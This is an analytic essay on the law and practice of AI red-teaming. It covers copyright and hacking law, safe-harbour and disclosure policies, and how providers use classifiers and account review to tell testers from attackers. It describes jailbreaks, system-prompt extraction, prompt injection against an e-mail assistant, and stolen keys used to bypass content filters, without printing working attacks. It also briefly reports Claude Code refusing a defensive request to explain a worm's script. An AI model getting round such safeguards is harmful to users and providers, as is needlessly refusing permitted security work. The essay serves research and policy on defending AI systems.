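The Register accepted that a login system is a textbook example of a measure that controls access, and warned that hacking one could well violate the section. But the researchers had described the milder acts of opening a new account after a ban or using a colleague's account. Most district courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person had no permission to use them, because the access control has worked as designed. The Register agreed, but added in a footnote that this was "not an approval of this conduct".

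A rate limit restricts how many requests a user can send in a given time. She found that it doesn't control access in the sense the section requires, because users comply with it by holding back, not by supplying a password or a key. One of the two workarounds was to wait longer between requests, which OpenAI's documentation explains how to do. The other was to change the network address the requests came from. She thought this was probably outside the section too, but said the record contained little evidence on it.

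The Register considered three kinds of safeguard, namely filters, hidden instructions to the model and safety training. None of them requires the user to supply anything to gain access, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass. A jailbreak prompt doesn't seem to disable them either, because the system processes it like any other prompt but produces an answer the company didn't want. She took the same view of fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on their own data and may weaken its safeguards, partly because the weakening can be accidental.

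The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls all this good news and says the Office "clarified" that these techniques alone do not violate section 1201. The Register was somewhat more tentative. She wrote that the conduct "does not seem to qualify" as circumvention, and tied her findings to the evidence before her. Her advice doesn't bind the courts, though a judge would probably take it seriously. It also covers only section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban may be safe under that section and still be unauthorised access under the CFAA.

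The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register in these proceedings, accepted her view of new accounts and rate limits but disagreed with her about jailbreaks that make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. It thought these would be circumvention, because the developer had trained the model to keep that text secret. This argument has some merit, since a system prompt is stored text that someone is guarding and so resembles a locked work more than a newly composed answer does. But safety training is an unreliable barrier, and the section covers only measures that control access "effectively", though courts read that word as describing how a measure works, not how well.

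A later ruling supports the Register's general approach. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, describes a December 2025 decision that crawling a website in defiance of its robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors should leave alone, does not violate section 1201. The file is only a request to keep out, and a usage policy is much closer to such a request than to a technical barrier.

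### Why the Register refused

The Register thought that if the research was already lawful, an exemption could do damage by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. She also found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own systems, not from section 1201 as the researchers had claimed. An exemption from that section would not oblige any company to keep an account open.

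Her evidence included the case of the artist whom Midjourney had banned. He opened two more accounts, lost those too, and still finished his project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with section 1201. Another study had excluded Baidu's chatbot Ernie from its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. Its researchers did not mention fearing a copyright claim.

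This was a fair reading of the section, but the Register asked for evidence that is hard to collect, because people who drop a project early rarely write a paper about it. She wanted specific examples of research abandoned because of section 1201, and found only general statements about a "chilling effect". The NTIA gave the researchers' statements more weight. It also pointed out that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than breaking a federal law, so the legal threat still matters even when researchers also risk a ban.

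The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering the next round of exemptions. A notice dated 28 October 2026 groups the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), but this overview doesn't show whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review, so the exemption for ordinary security research should continue until October 2030.

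### Flaws that are not security flaws

The existing exemption does little for researchers who study bias. The NTIA asked the Register to read "security flaw or vulnerability" to include discriminatory or infringing output. She declined because nobody had properly requested a wider exemption and because security research and bias research involve different uses. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission. A researcher who tests a chatbot on the company's servers has not acquired the device and often lacks permission.

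The Justice Department's promise to good-faith researchers has the same gap, so it does not clearly cover a team that shows a chatbot giving worse medical advice to people with foreign names. The team may not need the promise, because asking a chatbot medical questions from one's own account is unlikely to be a crime. The gap matters more when research on bias requires large numbers of accounts, invented identities or automated collection. The Federation of American Scientists says that both the CFAA and section 1201 expose researchers who study social media to liability, and that this has discouraged their work.

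A company can still rely on its contract with anyone who clicks "I agree". Stanford HAI found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research on safety and trustworthiness, including jailbreaks meant to assess threats to US national security. The two laws against hacking and circumvention do not affect these terms. The Register repeatedly described the researchers' problems as contractual, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left Amazon free to pursue claims based on its terms of service.

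Henderson and Lemley doubt that these terms would hold up well in court. They argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models write, and perhaps none in the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so they may have nothing to license. A company can still call its terms a contract, but some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover a stranger who copies a model's answer that a user posted online.

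This helps someone who copies a model's answers more than someone who jailbreaks it, because a company doesn't need a copyright to set rules for how customers use its service, including a ban on jailbreaking. A tester's better defence is that the company would find it hard to show what the breach had cost. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although companies had suspended accounts. In 2025, OpenEvidence made such claims in lawsuits against competitors.

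Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful, partly because companies' terms of use discourage good-faith research. They concede that companies would then have fewer tools against misuse. But even if every clause in those terms proved unenforceable, companies could still close accounts without going to court, which is the tool they use most.

### A lawsuit against thieves

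Microsoft has used the same laws against people who were clearly not testers. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to its complaint, they had stolen customers' keys to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, and built software that let others use the stolen access and bypass the service's content filters. Microsoft relied on the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and racketeering law, among others. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that customers of the scheme had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

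The CFAA claim was strong because the keys were stolen. Someone who uses another customer's key has no authorisation on any reading of *Van Buren*, so Microsoft did not need to argue that getting past a content filter is hacking in itself. The copyright claim was weaker because a stolen key is still valid, and most of the district courts that the Register cited would say that using one is not circumvention.

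Microsoft went to court instead of simply cancelling the keys because the defendants could steal more. A court order let Microsoft take over their website and gather evidence about who was behind it. A lawsuit against a lone user with a paid account and a jailbreak copied from someone else would be slow and expensive, and a ban would achieve nearly as much.

### Europe and Britain

A 2013 European Union directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access where the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The Supreme Court left open whether breaking a user policy or terms of service can be enough for a prosecution, but under the directive's preamble it should not be the sole basis for one. A jailbreaker with a valid account therefore seems fairly safe, unless a court decides that a model's safeguards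 are a security measure. However, member states may criminalise more than the directive requires, and its minimum rules contain no general defence for researchers.

In December 2025, Portugal added a safe harbour to its cybercrime law, which no longer punishes certain acts of unauthorised access if the person's sole aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them. The person must do no more than is necessary, report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data within ten days of a fix. The safe harbour does not cover phishing, deliberate damage or attacks that overload a service. It is much stronger than the American policy because it is part of the criminal law and a defendant can rely on it in court.

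The law also fits AI badly in places. A deadline that starts when a flaw is fixed may never start if the flaw has no fix. The law protects only people who seek no financial gain beyond their normal professional pay, which could exclude a freelance bug hunter who hopes for a reward, though such a person would usually have the company's consent anyway. Like its American counterparts, it covers only vulnerabilities, so it would not protect a study of bias.

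Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it has offered no defence for acting in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided that they meet certain safeguards. If those safeguards limited the defence to accredited professionals, it would not protect most of the hobbyists who jailbreak chatbots.

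### Chosen evaluators and uninvited testers

Newer rules written for AI tend to protect people whom a company or government has chosen. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories undertake to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to those models after release, and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

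The signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise has five conditions. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission. They must not deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and if they come across any, they must take only what they need, share none of it and delete it as soon as the law allows. They must not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety. They must not use their findings to threaten anyone. Finally, they must follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which must not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

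These terms are good because they cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, and dangerous behaviour in general as well as security flaws. But the promise is to evaluators who have been given access by the company, so a stranger with an ordinary account can't safely assume that it applies. It is also part of a code that the Commission oversees, and a researcher who lost an account might have no direct way to enforce it.

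In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Without such a rule, a tester who got a model to produce one would be committing a crime by creating it. Hardly anyone would want this permission to cover everyone who claims to be testing, so in this case it makes sense for permission to depend on who the tester is.

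That reasoning is weaker for other kinds of AI testing, but American state law has also focused on insiders and assessors chosen by developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It protects certain employees who report dangers, but gives no comparable protection to an outsider who finds the same danger by prompting a model.

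## Company promises to researchers and rules on disclosure

A company decides whether to sue a tester or close the tester's account, and it can promise in advance to do neither. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues, 23 researchers in all, asked AI developers to make both promises. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against research that follows stated rules. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of researchers who follow those rules. Both would cover research on security flaws and safety research, which the group defines broadly.

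That month, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation judged that few had kept the promise.

### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would declare the research authorised under the CFAA and give up any claim that the tester had circumvented a digital lock. For that research only, it would also waive the terms of service that forbid such testing. If someone else sued the tester, the company would take steps to make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

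The declaration about authorisation is probably the most valuable of these, because a company that has given permission in writing would struggle to deny it in court. Longpre and colleagues thought the legal threat was real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

The technical safe harbour is a weaker promise, because no company can guarantee that its automatic filters will never catch a tester. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it penalised by mistake. It would also arrange prompt, independent reviews of research proposals, hear appeals, and not restrict research because the results might hurt the company.

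In return, researchers would keep to duties much like IBM's, including a period of confidentiality, usually 90 days.

Each promise is much less useful without the other. Researchers protected from lawsuits still can't test anything without an account, and those with an account may drop a study on a lawyer's advice if they could be sued.

### Who would vouch for researchers

Longpre and colleagues would prefer that someone other than the company decide which accounts belong to researchers, because the company might favour people it likes. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes, and that applicants without contacts there may never hear back.

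Under one proposal, companies would let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve their own researchers for access. Each partner would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The suggested trial would run through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already passes on computing credits from AI companies. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in social media research, as the trusted intermediary for academics who studied Meta's user data.

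The arrangement has practical advantages for companies, which know whom to call if they notice a stream of forbidden requests from a university's key. But a partner that has to answer for misuse has a reason to turn down risky projects, which may be the ones most worth doing. A university also has little reason to vouch for a hobbyist it has never met. Longpre and colleagues themselves warn that companies could choose very few partners or leave out their critics.

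Companies that won't share the decision can instead set up a transparent process for access and appeals. Longpre and colleagues sketch a version in which researchers file a form before starting, giving their name, access key, affiliation, topic, timetable and any forbidden subjects the tests will touch on. If the filters later flag the account, the company looks for a matching form and can suspend the account if there isn't one.

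If the company has a form on file, it checks whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised institution, whether the flagged prompts fit the topic and dates the form states, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If it still has doubts, it can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

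Thirty days is a long wait for a student with a conference deadline, though it is better than no reply. The form is a good idea because a plan filed before the first prompt is better evidence of good faith than an explanation written after a ban, when the researcher knows which prompts need explaining. But the check on institutions fits badly with the group's own principle that protection should depend on conduct rather than on who is asking, since a hobbyist could follow every rule and still do badly on that check.

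### What seven developers offered in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven companies had a full legal safe harbour for research beyond security. OpenAI came closest because it had added "academic model safety research" to the work it protected, but the scope of that term was unclear. OpenAI had not answered an e-mail asking which research was exempt from its usage policy. Cohere's usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

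Only Google and Inflection gave users a reason when they enforced their rules, and Longpre and colleagues could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Despite having an appeals process, Midjourney had suspended researchers more often than any other company where Longpre and colleagues knew of cases. It blocked the credit cards and e-mail addresses of people it had banned, which made it harder for them to open a new account. Its terms warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

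The evidence on suspensions has limits. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies were wrong. Their account of how researchers felt came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research. It may understate the problem because it left out anyone who had given up.

Researchers had meanwhile adapted to the risk by doing much of their testing on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own machines with no account to lose, or on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. This probably left the more strictly policed systems with less outside testing.

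In a talk with the same title as the paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test. Neither safe harbour would address this concern about hiring.

### What has changed since

In February 2025 Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside testers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated that month, offers partial protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into technical flaws in its websites and applications, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems in what the models write. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate e-mail address. Since the promise not to sue covers only research that complies with the policy, it is doubtful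 whether someone who sends a jailbreak to that address can rely on the promise.

As in 2024, Anthropic reserves the final decision on who is acting in good faith, although it says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules. It makes no promise about their accounts. However, if Anthropic changes the policy, the old version continues to apply to flaws disclosed before the change.

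OpenAI has relied partly on testers it chooses. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI recruits a network of red-teamers by application and assigns them work at its discretion, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. An invitation may give testers better access, but it does not help people who find flaws without one.

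### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments are close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed two years earlier. The announcement does not mention account suspensions, so it lacks the technical safe harbour.

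HackerOne wrote a separate statement for AI because the existing protections were too narrow. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on this. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, says the new statement covers probing a model's behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness problems.

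A company can promise this only for AI systems it owns or controls. Suppose an airline builds a customer-service chatbot on an AI developer's model and adopts the framework. The airline can authorise a tester to attack its chatbot, but every prompt also goes to the developer's model, and the airline can't waive the developer's rules. If the developer's filters detect the attack, they may well cut off the airline's own access. The tester also has no permission to try the same prompt on the developer's own chatbot.

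Adopting the framework doesn't change a programme's scope either, so researchers still need to check which systems it covers. A company could advertise the protection while leaving its most important model out of scope.

It is hard to find an AI developer that has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement names none, though it mentions Anthropic as a customer. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne had the Gold Standard Safe Harbor turned on and the field for the AI safe harbour empty. These settings may be weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, while a company has to select the AI statement itself. Anthropic was also moving its reports to a public bounty programme at the time, and may have chosen differently there.

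Anthropic's programme rules appeared under HackerOne's Gold Standard badge but gave the company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. HackerOne holds that an organisation should not decide this by itself. A tester who read both could not have known which applied. HackerOne compares its statements to Creative Commons licences, which spare people from studying new terms each time. Its statements can only do this if companies also delete clauses that contradict them.

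### Would attackers claim the protection?

Attackers sometimes pose as testers, as the spies who misused Claude in 2025 did. Longpre and colleagues argue that such impostors would gain nothing from a safe harbour, because a researcher has to show afterwards that they kept to the rules.

This reply is convincing for lawsuits. A company sues after the event, when it can examine the logs, see whether the person sent a report and ask what happened to the output. If someone makes a false claim at that stage, the company loses little more than the time it takes to reject it. The company also gives up little by making the promise, because AI developers have rarely sued individual users.

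Suspensions are harder because they are meant to stop ongoing harm. If claiming to be a researcher kept an account open during an investigation, poisoners would make the claim to get a few more days of answers. The proposal avoids this by letting the company suspend first and reinstate later, but honest testers then lose access while they wait, and someone has to read the appeals.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in a week for asking about poisons, and five of them belong to testers. If all five testers appeal, and one in ten of the others appeals by pretending to be a researcher, the reviewers receive about 105 appeals, of which five are genuine. If researchers must register before testing, the reviewers can quickly reject almost all the false appeals because those accounts have no form on file. An impostor could file a form in advance, but would have to name an institution and a supervisor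 the company could call.

An attacker with a real university post or a registered researcher's stolen key would still pass the checks. And if a company later finds that a tester acted in bad faith, it cannot take back instructions the model has already given. For the most dangerous subjects, then, it makes sense to check people beforehand, even though this shuts out some honest testers. The same checks would be much harder to justify for a study of bias or insults, where an impostor gains very little.

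Longpre and colleagues concede that they had not fully addressed the counterarguments, and that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study. Their reply also leaves the company to decide what happens in the meantime, so how well researchers are protected depends heavily on how quickly the company handles appeals.

### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

A tester who has avoided a lawsuit and a ban still has to decide when to tell the company about a flaw and when to tell the public. Many don't know what is expected of them. Longpre and colleagues found that some researchers shared their results only with a few close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and left the public uninformed, especially about the most sensitive findings. Companies also differed greatly in how likely they were to answer a report.

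The Hacking Policy Council argued in 2023 that computer security's disclosure customs, including time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, should eventually apply when an AI model misbehaves. Transluce, a nonprofit lab in San Francisco that studies how AI systems behave, follows those customs only for a narrow class of flaws and judges the rest case by case, under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026.

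Transluce calls the narrow class *security vulnerabilities*. Such a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also meaningfully help malicious people do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most of these flaws are traditional security holes, but Transluce includes a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that expose dangerous biological or hacking abilities.

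Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce normally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to extend this and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw.

*Behavioural flaws* include sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental-health crisis. Before deciding whether to warn the developer, Transluce considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or harm it. For instance, knowing that a chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions would help a worried parent much more than an attacker.

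The two classes make sense for most flaws but leave a gap. Transluce gives a universal jailbreak as an example of a security vulnerability, but such a jailbreak may have no specific fix. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix from the class that gets advance warning, although they are among the flaws developers most need to hear about early. Transluce presumably doesn't intend this, and it would be better if the warning depended only on the possible harm.

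Transluce's policy also allows it to withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and to give the developer more detail than it gives the public. Transluce could therefore choose not to publish an unfixable jailbreak that elicits information about poisons, whichever class the jailbreak belonged to.

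### A standard for outside evaluators

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). This standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations that test AI systems. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it.

That is a modest demand, but it gives developers and the public a standard to hold an evaluator to. It also settles in advance a dispute that otherwise arises once a flaw is found, when the developer wants more time and the evaluator wants to publish.

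SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write the AEF-1 standard. To apply it, SecureBio says it asks for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got around them. It discloses in its public reports if its access was inadequate, and it accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove results just because they look bad.

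SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological information on its own initiative, either because the material is on a set list or after consulting outside experts. It then tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. This is a sensible way to report a finding that shouldn't be published in full, because readers at least know how much the conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

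AEF-1 sets conditions for organisations that test AI systems professionally, often under an agreement with the developer. Such agreements can override an evaluator's own disclosure rules. Transluce says a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its disclosure policy, in which case it will try to keep to the policy's spirit. Bounty hunters can face the same problem, since Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Hobbyists who have signed nothing may be freer to publish, though they may also have much less access.

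### Reporting a flaw to several companies

HackerOne cites a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, as one of the works behind its AI safe harbour. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to handle flaws that affect several developers.

A standard form would help companies check jailbreaks that work only some of the time. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a company that tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing only refusals. A good form would therefore ask how many attempts the tester made, how many succeeded, and what exact prompt, model version and settings the tester used. It should also ask which other models the tester tried or suspects, because the company receiving the report may not know that its competitors have the same problem.

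Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to send each company a separate report, and promises never to restrict such reports. This respects every company's rules, but the finder has to look up each address and track each deadline. Transluce may do some of this work itself by telling other developers, and the platforms that host their systems, about a security vulnerability that it reasonably believes may transfer to those systems.

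Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on its sharing of threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026. But the agreement won't necessarily cover developers outside the group or the many people who run downloaded models.

A single coordinating body could take one report and pass it to everyone affected. Finders would not have to contact each developer separately, and a small developer would hear about a flaw at the same time as a large one. However, the body would accumulate working attacks on most of the major models, so it would need very good security. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. The finder of a dangerous jailbreak might therefore first tell other developers only that the flaw exists and how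 to test for it, then send the working prompt to those who confirm that they are affected.

### When to publish

Anthropic asks researchers to tell nobody about a vulnerability until they receive written notice from the company. It says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no date after which researchers may disclose a flaw without that notice, so the wait could be indefinite if the flaw has no fix. Transluce's 60-day limit avoids this, as does the EU code's normal limit of 30 business days for chosen evaluators.

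The case for secrecy is strong if the flaw is dangerous and few people know about it, as with a new universal jailbreak that still works on day 61. Ordinary users can't protect themselves from someone else's use of a jailbreak, so knowing the prompt doesn't help them.

Prompt injection is different because the victims are users, who can act on a warning. If an e-mail assistant can be tricked into forwarding private messages, its users can disconnect it from their mailboxes immediately. Keeping quiet for 60 days leaves them exposed to anyone who has already found the trick. This is a good reason to warn them early, even if the technical details have to wait.

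A researcher can often publish a warning without publishing the attack. The warning can include the affected systems, the kind of harm, how often the attack succeeded and suggested precautions. Customers can then choose another product, and the developer comes under some pressure to act. Transluce also argues for withholding some of the prompts so that evaluators can use them later to check the repair. A developer that has seen every prompt may block only those and leave the general weakness unfixed.

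If researchers publish a warning but withhold the attack, other researchers can't reproduce the result, and the developer can more easily dismiss it as exaggerated. Even a vague description may also show a skilled attacker where to look. An independent evaluator could examine the evidence and confirm the finding without releasing the attack. This would help with doubts about exaggeration, but the description could still help attackers.

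Timing is even harder when the same flaw affects several systems. Suppose five developers receive the same report on the same day, and four block the attack within two weeks while the fifth doesn't reply. Publishing the prompt would expose the fifth company's users to the attack, but waiting for a reply would let the slowest developer delay publication indefinitely. It is probably best to keep to the original deadline and publish a warning that names the fifth company's system but omits the prompt. The finder would have to be particularly careful with downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies already in use. Transluce says it may withhold details about flaws in such models.

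Transluce may also give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect testers, since a company that threatens them may not learn of a flaw until it is made public. Withholding notice is a fair response to a company that has made private reporting dangerous. But users also suffer if their provider learns of a serious flaw at the same time as attackers, so notice is best withheld only for flaws that attackers can't readily exploit.

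## How providers separate testers from attackers in live use

A company that has promised to protect good-faith testers still has to find them in its live traffic, among far more conversations than its staff could read. Developers use a series of checks. The model may refuse a request, a separate program may flag or block it, and investigators may read the account's history before the company warns the user, restricts the account or closes it. The early checks can run on every conversation, but they mostly detect dangerous subjects. Reading an account's history gives better evidence of the user's purpose, but it takes too much staff time to do for more than a few accounts.

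### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one for help with stealing passwords, but most questions about security are more ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could be for patching it or breaking in. Providers can therefore learn from a refusal what the user asked for, but little about why.

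A *classifier* is a separate program that scores prompts or answers for signs of forbidden activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company used classifiers with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026 that it has since replaced. When the classifiers detected suspicious cyber activity, the system sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. The user could see which model had answered. This is a sensible way to treat someone whose purpose is unknown, because it gives an attacker weaker help and lets a tester flagged by mistake keep their account, though with a worse answer.

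OpenAI first applied these checks to whole accounts, so a flagged developer had to join a vetting programme to get the stronger model back. It planned to switch to judging most requests individually. This would help testers, since one suspicious question would no longer affect the next, but checking each request in isolation can't detect an attack spread across many of them.

Classifiers also have to let some risky work through. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons. The classifier barely interfered with two researchers who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, which can become medicines or poisons. Anthropic intended this, because a stricter filter would also have blocked drug research. But the company concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in technical fields where nobody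 can reliably identify the user's intent.

Even so, checks based on subject matter stop some defenders. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, refused its writer's request to explain a malicious script from a worm targeting Claude Code itself. The refusal included a link to a programme for vetted security professionals. The request was defensive, but a criminal who wanted to copy the worm could have asked for the same explanation.

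### What an account's history adds

An account's history can show what the user was working towards. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked ordinary, but the manager's briefings for a director, also written with Claude, openly described the work as a way round European trade controls.

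Providers may also investigate a request after blocking it. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with the chikungunya grant proposal, which aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Reviewers noticed that the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. They investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the proposal, and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The full investigation established concealment, but not what the users intended. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told other AI companies and the authorities.

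An account's harmless history proves little about its users if they have other accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of freelancers who were building software for drones that could choose and attack targets without human approval. The group used eight of the nine only for ordinary work, so someone reviewing one of those eight would have had no reason to worry.

The person using an account may also not be its owner. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. When keys are stolen, the account's history mixes the customer's requests with the thief's, and banning the account punishes the victim. Investigators have to work out who sent each request before they can judge the sender's intent.

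Some of the best evidence comes from outside the company, because outsiders can often see what users do with a model's answers, which the developer usually can't. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group.

### Warnings, restrictions and bans

OpenAI may tell users that it has temporarily limited their access or sent a request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. A warning lets an honest tester stop, explain or apply for vetted access, but it also lets an attacker know they have been noticed. The user's reaction gives the provider some evidence of intent, though a nervous student and a criminal may both stop without explanation.

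Restricting an account gives the company time to decide what to do, because it can reverse the restriction. Closing the account stops the harm more reliably but is a much worse mistake if the user was a tester, which is why researchers have asked for the technical safe harbour and a prompt appeal. Bans also don't always keep people out. Anthropic says the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request was using Claude again within days, and it has continued to ban accounts linked to the group as it finds them. OpenAI (2026) invites outsiders to report flaws in its enforcement of bans through a bounty programme.

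### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious and 500 belong to testers. Its filter flags 95% of both groups and 0.1% of everyone else.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged | Share of flagged accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 39% |
| Testers | 500 | 475 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | about 999 | 41% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 2,424 | 100% |

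About one account in 1,000 is malicious overall, compared with roughly two in five of those the filter flags. A team could review the 2,424 flagged accounts, but never all million. If the company banned every flagged account, though, most of the people it banned would not be attackers. Ordinary users would slightly outnumber attackers, because with so many users even a tiny error rate produces hundreds of mistakes. The company would also lose nearly all its testers and leave 50 malicious accounts open.

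Now suppose that reviewers read the histories. They clear 95% of the ordinary users and keep 95% of the attackers under suspicion, but they cannot tell testers from attackers, so they keep 95% of the testers too. About 1,404 accounts remain, of which 64% are malicious and 32% belong to testers. Few ordinary users are left, but there are still two attackers for every tester, as there were at the start. Only evidence that differs between attackers and testers can change that ratio, and examining their prompts further may not provide any.

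### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

Asking flagged users what they are doing may not reliably separate testers from attackers. Suppose that 90% of the 475 flagged testers say they are testing, and so do 60% of the 950 flagged attackers. About 428 testers and 570 attackers then make the claim, so a person who makes it is still more likely to be an attacker. If providers also kept accounts open for people who made the claim, more attackers would make it, and once 90% of them did, it would not help providers tell the two groups apart.

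Few people have a reason to falsely claim malicious intent. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, even from users it has vetted. But this rule mostly catches careless people. Anthropic regards open malice as a frequent sign that a user is not very sophisticated, since more capable attackers present their work as beneficial.

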